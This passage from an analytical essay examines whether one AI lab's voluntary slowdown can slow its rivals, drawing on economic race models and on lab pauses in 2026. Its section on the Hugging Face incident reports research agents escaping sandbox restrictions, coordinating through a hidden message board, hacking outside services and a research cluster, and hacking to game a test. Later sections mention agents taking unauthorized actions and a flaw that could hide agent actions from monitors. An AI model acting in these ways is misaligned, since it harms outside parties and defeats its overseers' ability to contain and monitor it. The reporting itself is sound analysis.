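It is also hard for investors to insist on caution. A trust has the right to elect most of Anthropic's board, but according to Sharma, outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year.

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. He describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every risk, so the warning may overstate what Anthropic's leaders expect. But if they believe even half of it, they stand to lose much more than a few billion dollars in sales by delaying development.

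Some of the labs' own staff want more caution. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, Axios reported. The same week, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over what he saw as a race with OpenAI, and said neither company was acting responsibly. A lab that loses good researchers this way has a commercial reason to be more careful. But when cautious people leave, fewer people remain to argue for slowing down.

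### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that a safety-minded lab can do more good at the front than by holding back. If it publishes good safety methods, others can adopt them. If its practices attract the best researchers, rivals have to match those practices. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works better for the leading company, though others can do it too.

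Recruits probably have this influence, since labs compete hard for a small number of people. It should work best for practices that rivals can easily adopt without delaying their next model, such as giving outside evaluators more access. In the autumn, Anthropic invited outside evaluators to work inside the company with access like that of its employees, without waiting for rivals to do the same. A White House accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

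Rivals would give up much more by copying a slowdown. A rival that keeps going may lose a few recruits, but it gains customers and narrows the leader's lead. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic was willing to bring in evaluators on its own, but wanted the rest of its pacing plan to apply across the industry. In November, Amodei wrote that the company had taken first steps toward voluntarily following the rules he proposed, but he still called for legislation.

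Amodei admits that a leader also speeds up the whole field, so the strategy helps only if its safety benefits outweigh the harm from faster progress. He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but nobody can observe how the other labs would have behaved without Anthropic.

*Two Anthropics* traces the argument for staying at the frontier to Anthropic's founding in 2021. The founders believed that powerful AI would arrive with or without them, so safety-minded labs had to stay at the frontier, where competition on safety would lead other labs to improve. The essay argues that this idea about competition now conflicts with the company Anthropic has become. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, and its spending commitments are now about 7,000 times that. A lab that needs to earn more is more likely to favor safety practices that don't reduce sales.

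Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Its dispute with the Pentagon is a fairly clear example of giving up revenue. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But a company can refuse a customer without slowing its work on new models, so the dispute is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would give up its lead.

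## Whether rivals would slow down too

A lab that slows down alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead, if its rivals keep their usual pace. Economists have built several models in which the rivals also choose their speed. Nobody has measured most of these models' inputs, so the models can't predict what Google or OpenAI would do. They are more useful for working out what a rival would have to believe, and be able to see, before it slowed down too.

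Formal work on AI races goes back at least to 2013, when Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman released *Racing to the Precipice* as a technical report, which appeared in a journal in 2016. In their model, developers choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the value of arriving first makes them less careful. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two equally good labs compete for a prize of $10 billion. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning. A lab that hurries always beats a careful one, but its haste may cause an accident that destroys the prize. The table shows a lab's expected winnings in billions of dollars.

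| | Accident risk of 20% | Accident risk of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs are careful | 5 | 5 |
| The lab hurries, its rival is careful | 8 | 4 |
| The lab is careful, its rival hurries | 0 | 0 |
| Both labs hurry | 4 | 2 |

With an accident risk of 20%, a lab does better by hurrying whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore hurry, and each can expect $4 billion instead of the $5 billion it could expect if both were careful. With a risk of 60%, a lab does better by hurrying only if its rival hurries too. The labs could then end up both hurrying or both being careful, and a leader that wants both to be careful mainly has to convince its rival that the leader will be.

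Some lab leaders talk as if they were in the second situation. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and notes that developers in *Racing to the Precipice* decide only once, so no lab can respond to what the others do.

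### More labs, more speed

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race among labs to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each lab divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. As more labs enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Dividing the same total resources among more labs therefore brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous.

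When there are more than a certain number of labs, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a lab that drops out still suffers if another lab causes a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a lab $60 billion, and there is a 50% chance that the other labs will cause one if it stays out. Staying out then costs the lab $30 billion on average. If it joins, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 55%, but the lab also gets a 15% chance of winning $100 billion, so its expected loss falls to $18 billion. The lab therefore joins, although it would much prefer that nobody raced.

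The same threshold determines whether limits on computing power would help. Giving each lab more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few labs, because they can do more safety work, but raises the risk when there are many.

If a lab can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A cautious public AI project could have a similar effect on private labs. But a promise isn't credible if the lab would gain by breaking it and nobody would notice. The result also depends on the model of the race. In Gan's model, described below, rivals sometimes speed up instead.

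### When a leader would wait for its rival

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. A firm that races gains one unit of capability per unit of time, and a firm that pauses keeps what it has. Safety research and better institutions raise the level of capability that the world can handle at a steady rate g, which is slower than racing. There is no risk while the best model is at or below this safe level. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits at any moment, and a pause doesn't remove this risk until the safe level catches up with the best model.

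A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Both firms therefore earn more if they advance together, but each would like to be ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy. In one equilibrium, which they call pacing, the firm that is behind races until it draws level. The leader races to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the safe level, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety, both advance only as fast as safety does.

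Cooperation thus requires the leader to give up its lead. A rival that keeps racing after the leader slows down may still be willing to cooperate, but the leader won't find out until the rival has caught up.

Whether pacing works depends on how dangerous racing is. The danger grows as the firms pull away from the safe level, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant risk per unit of time that would make racing forever, starting at the safe level, worth exactly as much to the firms as it is with the growing risk. If R is the value of that race per unit of current profit, and r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, then

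effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β).

| Effective hazard | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pace; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The two cutoffs come from what racing adds to profit growth. A racing firm gains capability faster than a pacing one by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than that, they would rather both race than both pace. If the rival will race regardless, its progress hurts the firm whether or not the firm races too, so racing adds the full (1 − g)α to the firm's profit growth. It is worthwhile for the firm to slow down, at least briefly, against a rival that never does only if the hazard is above this second cutoff.

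One of the paper's examples falls in the middle range, with an effective hazard of 0.9 between cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The leader starts exactly at the safe level, with its rival a little behind. If the leader races immediately, its future profits are worth 0.345 per unit of current profit. If it slows to the speed of safety, they are worth 0.340 if the rival races on after catching up, and about 0.370 if the rival slows down too. Slowing down therefore risks 1.5% of the value of the leader's future profits for a possible gain of 7%, so the leader should do it if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to follow.

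Faster progress on safety, higher risk and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But if capability is already far above the safe level, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period without growth while the risk of disaster remained. The model has only two firms, and safety advances at the same speed whatever they spend on it.

### What labs can see, and whom they trust

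In the same model, a lag between internal use and release makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a lab that prioritizes safety advances at half the speed of one that races, and each lab's progress stays hidden for six months. A lab that secretly returns to full speed gains a lead worth three months of racing before its rival sees anything. The rival can then start racing too, but the first lab keeps its lead.

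When the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing can therefore survive only if the lag is short enough. Pacing cannot survive even a very short lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, but it can survive a lag of any length if the hazard is above the upper one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the labs could effectively shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

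*Racing to Ruin* models a harsher choice, in which a firm that stops can never start again. The danger comes only from developing better technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. A monopolist stops when the next step would add more risk than profit, such as a 3% risk of disaster for 2% more profit. Fudenberg and Koh show that two competitors always develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. They may go further, since progress can be worth more to a firm with a strong rival.

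If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is also an upper limit on how far the leading firm goes. At some technology level, a firm would stop even if its rival had already stopped and continuing would give it a lead. Either firm can then safely stop first, because the other will see this and stop too. With one set of inputs from the paper, a monopolist stops at a level of about 1.9, and the leading competitor stops between that level and 3.5. A lab with no serious rival might therefore stop earlier than two evenly matched ones, though not at once.

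The upper limit can disappear when firms learn about each other's decisions late. In another example, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race forever if they take more than 15 units of time, on average, to notice that a rival has stopped. If they do race forever, a disaster is certain. When firms notice sooner, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second so that it can keep developing for a little longer.

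A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. The following results assume that detection takes two units of time on average.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms always race forever |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop together, but both may also race forever |
| Above about 17% | Two willing firms are less and less likely to race forever |

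If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing to stop, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most 4%. This little trust is enough because racing is extremely dangerous in this example. Future profits are worth more than eight times as much if both firms stop at once as if both race forever. A lab that thought a disaster was unlikely would need much more trust before it stopped first.

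Faster detection can even do harm when trust is low. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If detection takes longer than about 2.3 units of time, they may be able to stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each would rather wait to see whether the other stops, so neither does. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes less than about 0.6 units.

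### One lab's restraint and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a slowdown by one lab with a rule that binds all labs. Its model covers the takeoff from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research. In the baseline, racing labs devote 50%, and the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes all the inputs as illustrative.

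Slowing down reduces the danger because it gives safety research more time to produce results before each new level of capability. Gan measures this benefit as the reduction in total hazard (the risk added up over the whole takeoff) from one more month of delay. A lab accepts another month only if that reduction exceeds a certain threshold.

For a racing lab, arriving a month later has two costs. It has to wait longer for its profits, which costs r = 0.25%, and it becomes less likely to win the commercial prize for leadership. This second cost is κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. On the other side, the lab counts only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other labs bear the rest. Multiplying the costs by N gives the hurdle:

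Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3% a month.

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so none loses ground, and together they take the whole hazard into account. Their hurdle is just r, or 0.25% a month. A lab in a race therefore needs a safety benefit 33 times as large to accept the same delay.

| | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
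|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The research shares under a common rule look very small, partly because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even large cuts cause short delays. Halving the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff by only four months. The rule also maximizes what the labs gain at the end of the takeoff, without counting their sales along the way or the benefits to anyone else, so the 69 months are not an estimate of the best pace for society.

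Gan then lets one lab slow down alone while the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if one lab slows down | Catastrophe if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even when one lab almost stops its research, the others only cut theirs from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formula, this delays their arrival from 18 months to about 20. That two-month delay matters more than the fall in risk from 75% to 57% when judging whether one lab could slow the whole field.

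Most of that fall comes from the one lab's own slowdown. In the model, each lab contributes a third of the hazard, so if one nearly stops and the others carry on as before, the risk drops to about 61%. The rivals' slowdown accounts for only the last four percentage points. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, however, the danger depends only on the most capable technology, so removing one of three equal labs wouldn't help unless the others slowed down too.

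The rivals respond so weakly because two effects nearly cancel out. With one competitor out of the race, each remaining lab's chance of winning rises from a third to almost a half, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be cautious. But speed also affects a lab's odds most when the contest is close to even, which is a reason to move fast. Together, these effects lower the hurdle for the two remaining labs only from 8.3% to about 7.6% a month.

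The size of the prize determines which effect is stronger. With three labs, if one slows down slightly, the other two also slow down when the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it, and speed up when it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so the other two don't respond to a small slowdown.

Requiring more safety work doesn't remove the reason to race either. If every lab has to use 25% of its computing power for safety, racing labs increase their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so in this model it wouldn't slow the race.

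Open source would lead rivals to slow down too, at least in an ideal form where every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about building more capable models. All labs would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each would also bear the full hazard of its own research, since that research would advance everyone's models. Gan finds that they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out the harm that people could do with published methods.

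The results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If a full-speed takeoff has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The racing hurdle is then 1.7% a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. On average, the contest for the prize explains 44% of the gap between the two outcomes instead of 65%, and labs' disregard for the harm to one another explains the rest.

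Gan also didn't measure how strongly a head start affects a lab's chances. Gan assumes that racing labs use 50% of their computing power for research, and sets κ so that this is their best choice. The 8.3% figure therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but isn't evidence that it is that strong. All three labs also start level, so the model has no dominant lab whose rivals might welcome the chance to catch up.

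### A race between strangers

People don't always do what is best for them in a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which pairs of strangers played rival technology companies. The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who played in 2024 and 2025. Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20% chance of being the last.

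The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of losing everything, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that risk.

At the 90% level, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. Yet from the second round on, players in this group chose Unsafe 56% of the time, the same rate as in the 60% group. The rate in the 10% group was 64%.

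Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When they later searched for other patterns, the clearest one was that players copied each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, players who were further ahead were estimated to take slightly more risks.

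If labs copy each other as these players did, caution could spread as well as haste. In a simulation based on the experiment, starting with Safe and then copying the opponent was the most successful strategy at the 90% level, while always choosing Unsafe did best at 10%. But the players risked only their own winnings, with a few pounds at stake, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm the careful labs.

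### What would make rivals follow a leader

To slow down too, a rival would have to believe that racing puts its own future in serious danger. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. If a full-speed takeoff were only that dangerous, labs in the model would race at least as hard as in the baseline, even without a prize for being first. The survey questions weren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which is probably more dangerous than AI development in general. Still, a lab whose executives believe the risk is only 5% to 10% has little reason to slow down, even if it can clearly see the leading lab doing so.

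It would also have to expect the extra time to make AI safer. In Gan's model, if safety research makes no progress during a delay, each extra month only prolongs the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. A leader that spends the time on safety research and shows results gives its rivals a better reason to wait.

Existing models may also stay dangerous after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that in that case, a firm has a reason to stop only if further progress would increase the danger enough. A high but constant risk doesn't stop the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect. This is another reason an early slowdown is more likely to succeed than a late one.

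The leader and its rivals may disagree about who should make concessions. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader lets its rival catch up before they slow down together. If every lab instead slowed down by the same proportion, the leader would stay ahead, which it would presumably prefer. A rival that thinks it can catch up has little reason to accept a proportional slowdown unless it is very worried about the danger or expects something in return.

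Finally, each lab needs to know what the others are doing before they release anything. If a leader merely stops releasing models, its rivals can't tell whether it has slowed down or is using the time to get further ahead.

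## What happened when labs held models back

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back, for between 11 days and almost nine months. If one lab's restraint can slow the field, its rivals should have either had nothing comparable to offer during those delays or slowed down too.

### Withholding a finished model

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The lab published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had published an imitation of the same size, and the chip company Nvidia had announced a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters, both in August. OpenAI continued its research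 throughout, and in May 2020 it presented GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. The staged release kept a model of this size from the public for about six months, but there is no sign that it slowed work on better ones.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview followed a similar course in less time. After the announcement in April 2026, the public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class, while Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview all along. Later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another unusually large jump in cyber capability, though it may not have matched Mythos Preview in everything. A new training run takes about three months, so OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response. It evidently had the model almost ready, and Anthropic's caution did not stop OpenAI from releasing it.

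The announcement seems to have had more effect on the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that it pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. In June, the government made Anthropic take two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that by June 29, Mythos was back for limited use but Fable 5 was still unavailable. Because the government imposed this hold, it isn't evidence of what a lab would do voluntarily. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that the labs were constantly leapfrogging one another. If so, a company can lose first place after even a few weeks off the market.

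### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it never intended to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for succeeding. One, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, was about as large as its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models worked as agents, taking many steps without human help, inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). In many sandboxes, the agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another, but they could install software through the Artifactory service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around the restrictions. On May 12, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent used Artifactory to send requests to the internet. By late June, agents had administrator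 access, and on July 4 they overloaded the service until it failed. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which also erased the agents' message board. One internal team had noticed the board in late May, but the people handling the July outage did not know how important it was.

OpenAI then resumed testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 soon rebuilt the message board and began searching the internet for answers. They broke into an application on Modal, a cloud platform. On July 10, they found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and within two days they had administrator access to several groups of its servers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which the company did not name. Agents later took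 control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an alert exposed them on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but kept hacking because they had read online that the test also checked whether an answer came from exploiting the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the extra hacking gained them nothing. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to join in. OpenAI concluded that its newer monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but no such monitoring was running on these tests.

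OpenAI had no plans to release Internal Model 1, so delaying its release would not have prevented any of this. The company had to slow its own training and testing instead.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI quarantined Internal Model 1 and stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let this work resume one job at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26.

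On August 7, OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, and many jobs involving the model stopped until they could meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. But smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI wrote in its policy newsletter that it had not paused all research, training or products. At a briefing on August 18, its chief scientist, Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to keep advancing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Altman said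 the pause would affect later releases but a new model was still coming soon. Customers had access to Astra by September 11.

Anthropic also slowed down in the same period and took similar measures. It stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also gave pretraining researchers security tasks, and product teams stopped building new features.

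Anthropic had its own reasons to slow down, although it may look like a rival following a leader. In July, it had disclosed three incidents in which its agents took unauthorized actions on real systems during tests. Fortune (2026) compared the two companies' accounts and found that both partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments. Each lab had just seen its own models misbehave and would probably have slowed down regardless of what the other did.

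To outsiders, the whole frontier briefly seemed to have stopped. In August, the commentator M.G. Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that it felt "sort of paused". OpenAI released Astra weeks later.

The second pause was shorter but covered more. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, so the training pause lasted at most 11 days. Internal use had also resumed by late October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes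 frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

For those few days, OpenAI came close to pacing development itself, because its staff could not fully use the best models to build better ones. For part of that time, it had teams of agents try to escape from the new sandboxes. They found several previously unknown security flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. There were also second-hand reports, such as Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped a planned release over safety concerns.

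No other lab is known to have stopped training because OpenAI had, but the labs' leaders did talk about slowing down together. Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting in early September, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A few days later he publicly backed pacing AI development and said it would be worth the cost (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

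### Anthropic's delay without an incident

In November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks that no incident had forced. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's second essay in which he explains that the company wanted better protection for the model's parameters and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend.

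Anthropic also held models back at later stages. It postponed full internal use of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Staff used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems. But the pause on general release had hardly had time to affect customers. It was at most three weeks old when Eadicicco (2026) reported it on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on November 9.

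Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a large part of a three-month lead. At the rate METR measured in November, six weeks of progress lengthens the tasks a model can complete by about 30%. But if Anthropic leads by only four weeks, the last two weeks of a six-week delay just put it behind its competitors.

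The next model may not arrive exactly six weeks late, either. Researchers can use the extra time to plan a better training run, which would make up some of the lost time. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow later models too. The effect on public models won't be visible until 2027.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the shares jumped on the news even as criticism from the AI safety community mounted. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors might react differently to a delay of a year than to one of six weeks.

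OpenAI published its own statement that day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The statement also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", which suggests that this rival had not been persuaded to stop.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, the waits will delay it by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

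Häggström assumes that no progress happens during each wait, which he knows is generous. In practice, researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the previous one does, a wait of w days delays the next generation by

w(1 − 1/k) days.

| Effect of the new model on research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
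| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| No research possible without it | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |

Over six generations, a 14-day wait would therefore gain between 17 and 84 days, and a 90-day wait would gain about 3.5 to 18 months.

Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and a "first small step" toward a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen the 14 days. Even if the delay itself isn't useful, the experiment could be, because a lab has to work out which models count as advancing the frontier and how to keep staff from using one for forbidden research while they use it for everything else. Lawmakers would need answers to both questions to write an enforceable rule. Still, a short voluntary wait doesn't commit anyone to a longer one, and its main benefit would come from rivals or governments following.

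Häggström's deeper objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do. Amodei rejects the premise. He thinks AI can be built safely, and that stopping would let authoritarian states build it first.

Anthropic is reluctant partly because waiting alone would shrink its lead. Suppose it is two months ahead and each new model would double the speed of research. If only Anthropic waited 60 days each generation, it would lose 30 days of its lead each time, and a rival that didn't wait would catch up after two generations. Häggström doesn't see this as a reason to refuse, since two months' delay is better than none, but Amodei thinks it would mean giving up the influence that comes with being in front.

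### Safety, computing power or a bad training run

A company that is late with a model has an obvious reason to blame safety. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, some people online suspected that labs would start using such pauses to explain disappointing training runs. 刘 adds that outsiders can hardly tell a real safety pause from an excuse.

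Outsiders had more evidence than usual about why OpenAI paused. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI acknowledged its part in it, and had no reason to help OpenAI hide a poor training run. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, also published their own investigation. This evidence makes a purely commercial explanation unlikely, though it doesn't prove that every week of the pause was necessary. The public has little evidence of the motive for Anthropic's November delay besides Amodei's account, which the METR evaluators working inside the company may be able to check.

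Outside evaluators may be able to confirm that a lab's systems had real problems, but not that the lab used a delay well. In October, METR and Redwood disclosed that an earlier review of OpenAI's systems had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters noted that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

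Restrictions caused by a shortage of computing power usually look different from those made for safety. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access, which would make little sense if the model were too dangerous to sell. Restricting Mythos Preview both limited misuse and saved computing power, but choosing software defenders as its users suggests safety was at least part of the reason.

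Weak results and technical trouble can cause delays too. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed its largest Llama 4 model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. That August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek's next model was late after the company had trouble training it on Huawei's chips. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If a company spends a delay retraining the model and then advertises better scores, poor performance probably caused the delay. New safeguards or access for fewer users would suggest that the company was concerned about safety.

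Some models are late only in certain countries. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research institute GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and gives the most likely reason for each regional delay, based on public sources. A model that Americans can already buy hasn't been held back at the frontier, even if its European release is delayed. Researchers could use the same method to study worldwide delays if they also recorded whether the company's staff kept using the model and what the company changed before releasing it.

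### Why a slowdown would be hard to see

The pauses of 2026 were so short that a slowdown across the whole field might not have shown up in public data. The table shows how much the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would normally rise over the length of each pause, at a rate of 14 points a year.

| What the lab held back | Length | Internal use meanwhile | Normal progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
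| General release of a Mythos-class model | 9 weeks | Continued | 2.4 points |
| OpenAI's training for release, summer | 2 weeks | Partly restricted | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | Up to 11 days | Mostly stopped | 0.4 points |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least 6 weeks | Continued with existing models | 1.6 points |

If OpenAI's summer pause had delayed every lab in the world by two weeks, it would have lowered the index by half a point, which is well within the index's margins of error. METR's November estimate of task lengths shows that progress was still fast after both of OpenAI's pauses, but not whether it would have been slightly faster without them.

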